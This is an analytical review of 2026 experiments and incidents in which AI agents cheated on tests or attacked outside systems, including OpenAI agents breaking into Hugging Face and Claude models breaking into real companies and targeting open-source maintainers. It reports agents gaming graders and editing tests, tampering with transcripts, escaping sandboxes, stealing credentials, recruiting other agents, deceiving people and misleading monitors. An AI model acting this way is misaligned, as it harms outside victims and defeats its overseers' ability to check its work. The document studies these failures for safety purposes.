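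Agents either edited the tests or changed their own program to produce the answers the tests required. On the tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

Making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing them, but it left the other ways of cheating available. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also worsened performance on tasks that had honest solutions.

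Giving agents an acceptable way to stop often worked better than restricting their access. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with relatively little loss of ordinary performance. These agents were apparently willing to forgo a high score when they had a permitted alternative. Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less, so this option won't work equally well for every model.

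Ozer and Nti set much smaller impossible tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. In their 600 preregistered runs, GPT-5.6 cheated 86% of the time, Qwen3.7-Plus 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%. The two Claude models that never cheated reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs.

Of the 264 runs in which an agent cheated, only 27 involved editing the test file. In the other 237, the agent rewrote its own solution to satisfy the faulty test. This refines the opportunity account's prediction for the coding agent with forty tests. The test file is easy to reach, but the agent's own code is even easier to reach, and the instructions didn't forbid changes to it. The explicit ban on editing tests may have led agents to change their own code instead. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment without the ban to find out.

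No agent in this experiment attacked its overseers, but this is very weak evidence about what agents prefer, because the agents worked in isolated containers with no network connection and the researchers kept the logs outside those containers. Ozer and Nti propose giving agents a log they can edit, to see whether any would tamper with it.

### Warnings, pressure and unclear instructions

In Ozer and Nti's main analysis, the estimated odds of cheating were 1.76 times as high under pressure and 0.60 times as high with the auditor notice. Both estimates were in the expected direction, but neither was significant after correction, so it remains unclear whether these effects are real.

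The notice's effect varied widely between models. It reduced cheating from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, which Ozer and Nti added later. Cheating rates hardly changed for DeepSeek and Qwen, although both mentioned the possibility of detection much more often in their reasoning. One Qwen agent edited the test anyway, reasoning that a human auditor would understand why the correction was necessary. These comparisons between models were exploratory and need repeating.

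The type of pressure also seemed to matter. Among the three models that cheated in the main experiment, telling agents that they had repeatedly failed raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, whereas threatening them with shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%. The threat should probably have had more effect if these agents had a strong standing goal of survival. Ozer and Nti suggest that models may recognise an explicit threat as a sign that they are being tested.

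*From 8B to Frontier* found similar differences in the blackmail scenario. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 91% to 71% when the instructions mentioned a compliance team that would review its actions, and to 9% when they included an explicit safety instruction. DeepSeek V3.2 still blackmailed in 94% of runs with the compliance notice. A notice can therefore act as a guardian for some models, but a developer can't assume it will.

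Ozer and Nti's clarifying sentence, which ended the cheating, was much more effective. Without it, the five models that cheated did so in 88% of the matching runs. The sentence gave the specification priority, told agents to leave the faulty test failing, and said that reporting the conflict was acceptable. It therefore both resolved an ambiguity and offered a permitted way out, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

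Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the earlier cheating. In 97% of the runs where an agent cheated, it recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted, but agents explained the conflict clearly in only 30% of the final reports. An agent that honestly believed the tests had priority would have had little reason to leave the conflict out. Kimi K3 usually explained it, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never explained it clearly.

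Clear instructions also work less well on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on self-contained problems from over 85% to 1% by telling it to stop if a test was wrong. On realistic multi-file tasks, a similarly strict prompt reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. Developers should include such an instruction because it takes almost no effort, but they would be unwise to rely on it alone.

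### Punishment and prevention in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared punishing harmful actions with blocking them in a simulated town of ten agents, all running the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, and could also punch, intimidate or steal from one another and set fire to buildings.

Under deterrence, agents could report a crime after it happened, and the simulation punished the offender if it could verify the report. Under prevention, the software blocked criminal actions before they took effect. In the second of four studies, agents committed 191 crimes in five runs without enforcement, 267 and 260 under two forms of deterrence, and none under prevention, because the software was designed to block every attempt.

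Deterrence had little chance to work in that study, because victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime and rarely did. The third study let victims report crimes from anywhere. Agents then reported about a third of crimes, but punishment still didn't stop the main offender. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes in that study and received 54 of its 57 punishments. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. The result therefore mainly reflects one character whose instructions encouraged the behaviour that the punishment was meant to discourage. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues made proof of a reported crime certain, the other nine agents committed 11 crimes instead of 28, so they may have been deterred. The three researchers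 designed the prevention system they tested, although they preregistered the studies and published every run.

This town is unusual among the experiments because offenders could choose among several victims. Anchor and other offenders committed crimes against agents who had reported them, which the researchers describe as retribution. That would support the prediction that agents act against their overseers. But an offender choosing at random among nine others would pick any particular reporter 11% of the time, so some of these crimes would have targeted reporters by chance.

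The fourth study gives a rough indication of how Anchor chose its targets. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations, and in one condition Anchor's organisation secretly let its own members commit crimes. Anchor committed 71, 39 against its three colleagues and 32 against the six outsiders, so it didn't target only rival organisations. If it had spread its crimes evenly across the nine agents, only about 24 would have been against colleagues. Anchor may have met its colleagues more often, or found them more useful for creating conflict.

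In one run, preventing one crime also led the agents to commit another. The researchers had allowed a limited number of each crime, and when the agents used up their allowance for intimidation, they started punching. A control that blocks only the most common harmful action can make a worse one more likely.

### An experiment that would measure target choice

In most of these experiments, the target that blocks the agent is also the easiest to reach and the least protected. For example, the executive who is about to replace the model has a secret in the inbox, and the faulty test that blocks the task is in a file the agent can edit. When these features always occur together, even thousands of runs can't show which one led the agent to choose that target. A better experiment would offer several targets and vary the features independently.

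Two papers are partial precedents. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026), an agent chooses which of many machines to engage, but it is playing an attacker. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured the effect of task proximity differently, and found that agents took up harmful goals planted by an attacker in 78.8% of runs when the goal was close to their task and in 12.2% when it wasn't.

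Suppose the agent repairing the currency converter still needs the table its fortieth test uses. It can try four systems it has no permission to use: the server that monitors agents, an account with spare computing power, a colleague's private folder and an outside company's server.

| Target | Access | Contains the missing table | Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring server | Password in the agent's folder | Yes | Yes |
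| Computing account | Password in the agent's folder | No | No |
| Colleague's folder | Several further steps | Yes | No |
| Outside company's server | Several further steps | No | Yes |

Each feature appears twice, and no two features always occur together. A second arrangement would reverse the last column. The researchers would rotate the four systems through the rows of both arrangements. This would give eight versions, in which each system has each combination of features once. The monitoring server would be easy to reach, and would contain the table, as often as the outside company's server.

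The agent would need to know which systems contained the table and which had a guardian, because features it hadn't noticed couldn't affect its first choice. The guardian should be able to block an intrusion, and a blocked attempt would still count as a choice. To reduce the "Chekhov's gun" effect, the documents should mention all four systems equally often and in random order.

If researchers ran each version 50 times, the agent might attack something in 80 of the 400 runs. If the table made no difference, about 40 of the first targets would contain it, because half the available targets do. If 70 did, task proximity would clearly matter. An agent with no special interest in its overseers would attack the monitoring server first in about 20 of the 80 runs. If it did so in 50, access, relevance and guarding couldn't explain the excess, and a standing goal would become much more plausible.

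Researchers could use a conditional logit model, with attacking nothing as one of the options, to estimate all these influences together. They should also run a version of the experiment in which the agent can finish its task honestly, to see whether it still attacks the monitoring server or the computing account.

Another version could block the agent's first choice and let the run continue. That would measure displacement directly by showing whether the agent moves to another system containing the table, gives up, or acts against the guardian. Half of these runs could also let the agent report that the task is impossible.

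Well-behaved agents would produce very little data, which is the main practical difficulty. If a model attacks something in only 1% of runs, 400 runs would yield about four choices of target, too few to estimate which targets it prefers. Researchers could collect more data by restarting agents partway through transcripts of real incidents, as Anthropic has done, but the agent may already have chosen its target by that point in the transcript.

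## Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had several days and many possible targets, which most designed experiments don't offer. They started with a software repository inside OpenAI and ended with OpenAI's research systems.

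OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day. METR tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and it carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Tasks that no model had solved

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a flag. The instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

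The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Some of those 198 were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. The agents set up a message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were unsolved ones, which made up only 22% of the test. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents with larger reasoning budgets joined the board more often, so having time to explore mattered as well as being stuck.

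OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR found about 1,200 of them on the board. Most agents that took the test never joined the board.

### The package repository and the other agents

The agents' first target was Artifactory, a repository from which OpenAI let them download software packages. It was one of the few systems they could reach from the sandbox, and it had internet access, which they lacked.

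Agents had begun misusing the repository during training two months earlier, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent needed documents from Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet, couldn't open them, and tried unsuccessfully to get online through the repository. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the repository asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the repository as a message board.

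The agents broke the isolation OpenAI intended by contacting each other. This was easy because they shared one repository, and useful because another agent might have the missing file or be working on the same task.

The agents seem to have been trying to finish whatever task they were given, although a standing goal would also predict behaviour that recurs across such different tasks. OpenAI found an ordinary cause in its training records, which showed that agents had been rewarded for similar behaviour. For example, it had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one training run behind the research model.

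OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, which *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) counts among the company's missed chances. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the repository, and by July 4 their traffic had made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Within a day, agents had found new ways to get online and leave messages. They pursued the same target by a new method, which is a simple case of displacement.

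The board that agents later used to organise the attack began on the evening of July 8. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the flawed component's output, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

### From an open sandbox to Hugging Face

On July 9, the agents started running code in a sandbox that belonged to someone outside OpenAI. A customer of the cloud company Modal was using it for CyberGym, a similar test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet. The agents could already get online through the repository, but the sandbox made this more convenient. The opportunity account predicts this kind of victim, a stranger who posed no obstacle to the agents and whose unguarded system saved them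 some effort. The agents also found exposed credentials for accounts on other services and used one of those accounts to store files.

The agents became interested in Hugging Face before they had a way to get in. On the morning of July 9, the agent that had started the board noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, and asked whether anyone had credentials. The next day, a different agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to open accounts and requesting access to private datasets, and some owners agreed.

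The attack grew rapidly on July 11, after an agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Their chance of success had improved that morning while their tasks stayed the same, so the increase is good evidence that opportunity affects the choice of target. However, agents were also urging one another to join, which may explain part of the increase. They had originally looked for credentials because Hugging Face was relevant to the test.

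Before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, the agents downloaded four of its private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose agents were responsible.

### Stored solutions or clues about the grader

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and reported that they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's forensic evidence supported this account. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Axios quoted, reported that the only customer files the intruders accessed were solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges in five datasets.

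METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to break into anything to get it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected the grader to check the transcripts of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. Agents that had already seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected to fail even if they later found a proper solution.

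The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get around this check, but OpenAI had not set it up, and they could have passed by submitting the flag they had calculated. A defender therefore has to judge task proximity by what an agent believes about its task, which the defender may not know.

METR used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have more than one motive.

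| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of these agents must have had both of the most common motives, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. The AI model labeled the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't check these labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate because a record of a successful run contains a solution and might also show how the grader judged that run.

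The order of events favours METR's explanation. The agents could calculate flags well before they attacked Hugging Face, and they had already spent about two days looking for ways to fool the grader. They tried to swap in easier versions of the programs they had to attack, alter their transcripts and interfere with the grading. An agent that knows its task is impossible also has little reason to search for the proper solution. Hugging Face's records can show which files the agents took but not why, so stolen solutions are compatible with either motive.

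Some agents probably did want solutions, and OpenAI's August report still describes them as trying to find solutions online. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. Readers therefore can't check its account of motive against what the agents wrote, as they partly can with METR's account.

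iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* (2026) describes the attack as an attempt to conceal a cheat that the agents had already pulled off. This goes slightly too far. The agents had calculated flags, but they were still looking for a way to get credit for them.

Many agents had no clear plan. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find logs from earlier agents, and reasoned that even failed attempts might contain new ideas. Swarm traces' study of the public traces the agents left, *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, reports that agents also searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation. The agents mostly wanted credentials and infrastructure for the test, though their interest in these looks more like instrumental convergence.

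Under either explanation, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass the test. They couldn't get what they wanted directly from the grader, so they looked for clues elsewhere. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", which fits both explanations.

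### The limits of METR's investigation

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and OpenAI set the period it covered, June 26 to July 13. That period excluded the misuse of the repository in May and the compromise of OpenAI's systems on July 19. METR also didn't examine whether the agents attacked targets unrelated to Hugging Face, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its findings about motive therefore cover only one attack and can't rule out that the same models would pursue other aims elsewhere.

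Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Their first transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, but OpenAI later gave them a fuller set, and the final 1,300 or so transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said it had disclosed any redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

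More seriously, the investigators couldn't read most of this material themselves, because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. These problems hardly affect the finding that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face but matter much more for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, since a model that sympathized with an agent could easily miss such attempts.

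### Agents that recruited other agents

A few agents chose work for many others. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while that coordinator was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. During the attack on Hugging Face, different coordinators became more important and divided the agents among separate parts of the operation.

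A handful of agents identified Hugging Face and found ways in, and most of the others joined after reading about it, so the attack doesn't represent 700 independent choices of target. In terms of crime pattern theory, the board enlarged every agent's awareness space. Once one agent posted a credential, hundreds of others knew about a target they might never have found on their own.

Recruiters also persuaded agents to risk failing their own tasks. They looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments, such as crashing the program the agents were supposed to attack to see whether an easier version would replace it. When one agent with some budget left was reluctant, a recruiter told it that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, and that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent apparently agreed.

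These sacrifices are evidence against a strong standing goal of survival. Many of the volunteers gave up little because they expected to fail anyway, but at least one agreed to end its run with a very large budget remaining.

OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this led them to collaborate through improvised channels too. The goal account and the opportunity account both largely leave out the tendency to help other agents. An agent with this tendency may attack a target because another agent needs it, even if the target is useless for its own task. To predict its targets, a defender would have to know which other agents it can communicate with and what they are trying to do.

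### What the agents refused to do

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR counted 533 agents as active on the board around the start of the attack, and more than 90% of them joined it. Most of the rest may have been busy with something else. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the harm this could cause.

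The agents were more careful about contacting a person. One found an email account it could use through the outside sandbox, and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access. It asked the board to approve or veto the email. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving access, and the first agent obeyed. METR thinks the vetoing agent probably took part in the hacking too.

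This was a strange distinction, because a polite email would have done far less damage than the break-in. Some inhibition protected the dataset's owner but barely protected the company hosting it. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent that is reluctant to harm one kind of target will be reluctant to harm others.

METR also found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none of them did.

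### Whom the agents tried to deceive

At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% succeeded on a small scale, usually in tests that made a command's result appear different. The agents didn't find a way to erase earlier evidence that they had seen a calculated flag.

The agents' tampering with records fits the opportunity account better than the goal account. The goal account does predict tampering, because it is an attack on oversight. But in the cases METR examined, the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated grader, which they regarded as the obstacle to a passing score. They made no comparable attempt to disguise their written reasoning, which would have exposed the plan to any human who read it. A human who relied on the altered transcripts could still have been misled, whatever the agents intended.

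Other deception did affect humans. One agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look like a routine diagnostic test. Agents frequently planned ways around automated security checks at both companies, and *Swarm traces* reports that they ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove evidence of their work. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, but its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol matters most for findings of this kind.

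### OpenAI's own research systems

The agents had been trying to use the repository against OpenAI's evaluation since July 9, when they started planting altered copies of the programs they had to attack. If the evaluation had loaded one of these copies, the flag would have been much easier to get, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. On July 13, agents regained administrator access to the repository.

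On July 19, agents moved from the repository into other parts of OpenAI's research systems. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and had found keys and code that earlier agents left in the repository, so the earlier attack had made OpenAI's systems easier for later agents to reach. These systems were also closer to the evaluation than anything at Hugging Face.

At 14:43, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The two accounts make different predictions when agents have wide access and a chance to interfere with oversight, and this was the closest the incident came to that situation. OpenAI's timeline lists no attempt to disable the monitoring tool. About two hours later, an agent took control of the connections to the program it had to attack, and at 17:34 agents captured a flag. They had also created a new administrator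 account, which would be useful for the test but would also be useful to an agent that wanted lasting power.

OpenAI began stopping the runs three minutes after the agents captured the flag. The agents had held the monitoring credentials for less than three hours, which may have been too short for some of them to notice what they had. METR did not study the transcripts from that day, so there is no independent account of what these agents were trying to do.

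## Whom agents attacked in other hacking tests

OpenAI's agents had to misuse a package repository to get online before they could attack Hugging Face. In several other hacking tests in 2026, agents could already reach the internet, because of a mistake or because the testers allowed it. Most of these agents worked alone, so they had to find their own targets instead of reading about them on a message board.

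### How Claude models found their victims

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers the three break-ins by Claude models that the company had disclosed in July and an earlier one that it found later. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular built, and Anthropic set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of a user. It attacked the intended system for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else that belonged to the company. It found a website it could reach, which belonged to a real company with a nearly identical name. The agent downloaded the users' email addresses, read some of their data and deleted an account. It stopped only when the site no longer responded.

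Four separate runs of this exercise led to attacks on the same company, so the choice wasn't due to chance. OpenAI (2026) described a very similar case from Irregular's tests, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. A shared name matters a great deal to an agent looking for a particular company, but is useless to one that wants lasting power.

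Claude Mythos 5 got the idea for its malicious package from a document in its exercise. According to the document, someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain package, and the agent noticed that the package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Anthropic thinks that publishing a package under that name may have been an intended solution, but the registry was real.

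The registry removed the package in less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems had installed it by then, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages. These companies were exposed because they do this checking on other people's behalf.

The agent spent most of its 1,881 actions trying to get an account with the registry. Its attempts to pay for a phone number, which included looking for cryptocurrency, resemble the search for resources that instrumental convergence predicts. But after those attempts failed, the agent found a free email provider. Anthropic's timeline lists no further attempts to get money, so the agent apparently wanted it only for the phone number.

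An unreleased research model attacked an outside company because its assigned target disappeared. The target machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down while the agent was still working. The agent went looking for it and ended up on the internet, where it scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It focused on network addresses near the missing machine's and assumed that the computers there were targets for other contestants. It tried to enter several and got into one, a company's web application that exposed its credentials on a public page.

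That victim was close to the original target and badly protected, much like the homes that burglars chose in The Hague. Burglars stay nearby because travelling farther takes more time and effort. The agent could have reached a faraway address just as easily, but it started with nearby ones because they seemed more likely to belong to the exercise.

The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but an error in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to abort seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it found and entered an outside organisation's machine, discovered a password in a file there, and used the password to become an administrator.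 It also read one person's private information.

Three of these four models turned to strangers only after failing to reach or break into the target Anthropic gave them. This is displacement, and the agents moved from one target to the next mostly because the new one seemed connected to the task. Poor security then determined which of the plausible targets they could enter. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the agents cared how rich or powerful their victims were.

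### How rare the attacks were

Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to attacks on outsiders. That review missed some transcripts, including the Opus 4.6 run. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, training and other sources. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model reviewed them. The model found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

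Seven runs in 481 million is reassuring, but most of these agents presumably couldn't reach a stranger's system, and many could finish their tasks honestly. A better estimate of how agents behave when they have the opportunity would include only those that had internet access and were stuck. In the British government's test, where every agent had internet access and a hard task, 8% of runs included unsanctioned actions.

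### Replaying the incidents with different evidence

Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents, changed some of the information in front of them, and recorded what they did next.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added hints that the internet was real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead in about 45% either way |
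| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that it was connecting to a live system on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it just before the action that only systems named in the task were in scope | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
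| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | It acted in 23%, almost always by only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction from the operator prohibiting access | It never acted against the company |
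| Research model | Allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed | It always quit within four turns of finding that its target had shut down |

The first result for Mythos 5 is the most worrying because the hints changed what the model wrote about its target but had no clear effect on whether it attacked. In one replay, it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". A developer who read only the model's remarks about possible harm would have expected it to be more careful than it was.

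An outright statement worked much better. In 22% of replays, Mythos 5 then looked for a simulated route, which suggests that it preferred a legitimate target when it could no longer explain the evidence away. The scope reminder also worked, but its effect faded quickly as the model continued with its plan, and Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum was responsible. Developers who rely on such reminders should repeat them just before risky actions, because a rule given at the start of a 34-hour run may have little influence by the end.

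More evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, which already said it was real 89% of the time when Anthropic asked. But the model also said it had permission in 75% of its answers, usually because the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name. When Anthropic asked who had given this permission, the model always conceded that it didn't have any. It had almost never considered that question without being asked. The model treated being able to reach the site as evidence of permission, which gives access a second role in target choice that the criminological theories don't include.

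Of these incidents, the research model's replays come closest to repairing the coding agent's fortieth test. Anthropic gave the agent a way out of its task without making the stranger's system any harder to enter, and the agent took the way out. An agent that wanted internet access for its own purposes would have had a reason to stay. The early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to abort eight times, also seems to have attacked strangers partly because it couldn't leave.

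Timing also mattered. When Anthropic offered the research model the same way out later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays. When Anthropic showed the model only clear evidence that its targets were real, it never attacked them but always began searching for other targets that might be simulated, so protecting one target doesn't help much if the agent still has an impossible task and a long list of other addresses.

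Anthropic also ran tests in which a safeguard from its coding product blocked dangerous actions but let the agent continue. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the blocked action. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to exploring, without attacking anyone new. Anthropic ran only a few of these tests, but they suggest that displacement depends on the model as well as on the alternatives available.

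In all these replays, the model starts with a long record of what appear to be its own earlier decisions, many of them harmful, and it may continue that pattern partly to stay consistent. Every condition begins with the same record, so the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

The July diagnosis of an operational failure depended on the models' written statements that they were in a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted that they believed this. In September, it acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

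Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The evidence it saw during the run gave it good reason to reconsider. Anthropic later showed each piece of that evidence, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

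Mythos 5's stated beliefs also changed after it chose its plan. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it chose the plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although there was more evidence by then that the internet was real. The plan seems to have influenced the model's beliefs more than the reverse.

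Anthropic now describes the models' selective reading of the evidence as biased reasoning, and their persistence with a task despite possible harm as recklessness. Some tests of the models' internal activity suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive.

The new diagnosis puts more of the blame on the models, but it doesn't change the explanation of how they chose their targets, because both faults concern how a model pursues its assigned task. Biased reasoning does increase the number of possible victims, since an agent that believes it should attack only legitimate targets may still attack a stranger's server if it convinces itself that the server is part of the exercise.

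The revision also undermines the July report's most encouraging finding, that Anthropic's newest model, the research model, stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome therefore looks lucky, though the model may have stopped later in other replays, since it would have had many more chances to reconsider.

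A model's biased reasoning can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them.

Almost everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them, although its September findings were less flattering than its first account. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incident period. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's wider claims about misalignment for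 METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they relied only on the company's risk report, so their review isn't an independent check on why the agents chose these victims.

### Newer models in similar situations

Anthropic also built simulated exercises in which an agent could get the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, planting a malicious package or deceiving a person. The rate was lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

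These rates are probably too high as forecasts, because another AI model ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully only after they correctly wrote that the environment was simulated. Attacking an obviously fake company is arguably not wrong, but Mythos 5 also described real companies as simulated.

Training probably explains part of the improvement. Anthropic had given models some impossible practice tasks and rewarded them for accepting failure. It left these tasks out when training the released version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the released model averaged 4.1, while a version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged 2.8. If agents attack strangers because they can't accept failure,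 teaching them to accept it should protect strangers of every kind.

In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. All the models had the same opportunity, so this is further evidence that training affects whether a model attacks an available target.

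### Why software maintainers became targets

UK AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in a simulated network and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

Gooding describes the most serious case in *UK Cyber Test*. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional scenario, which by coincidence matched a real open-source software project and two developers who had nothing to do with the test. The agent wrongly concluded that a computer inside the simulated network would automatically install updates from this project, so it expected that any malicious code it added to the project would run inside the network it was trying to enter.

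The agent targeted the project's maintainers because they decide which changes the project accepts. It offered them a real bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, and researched them to learn how to win them over. It invented people to vouch for the code and sent the maintainers messages and files under false names. It also left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that might read the project's pages, which would have given it another way to get its code running.

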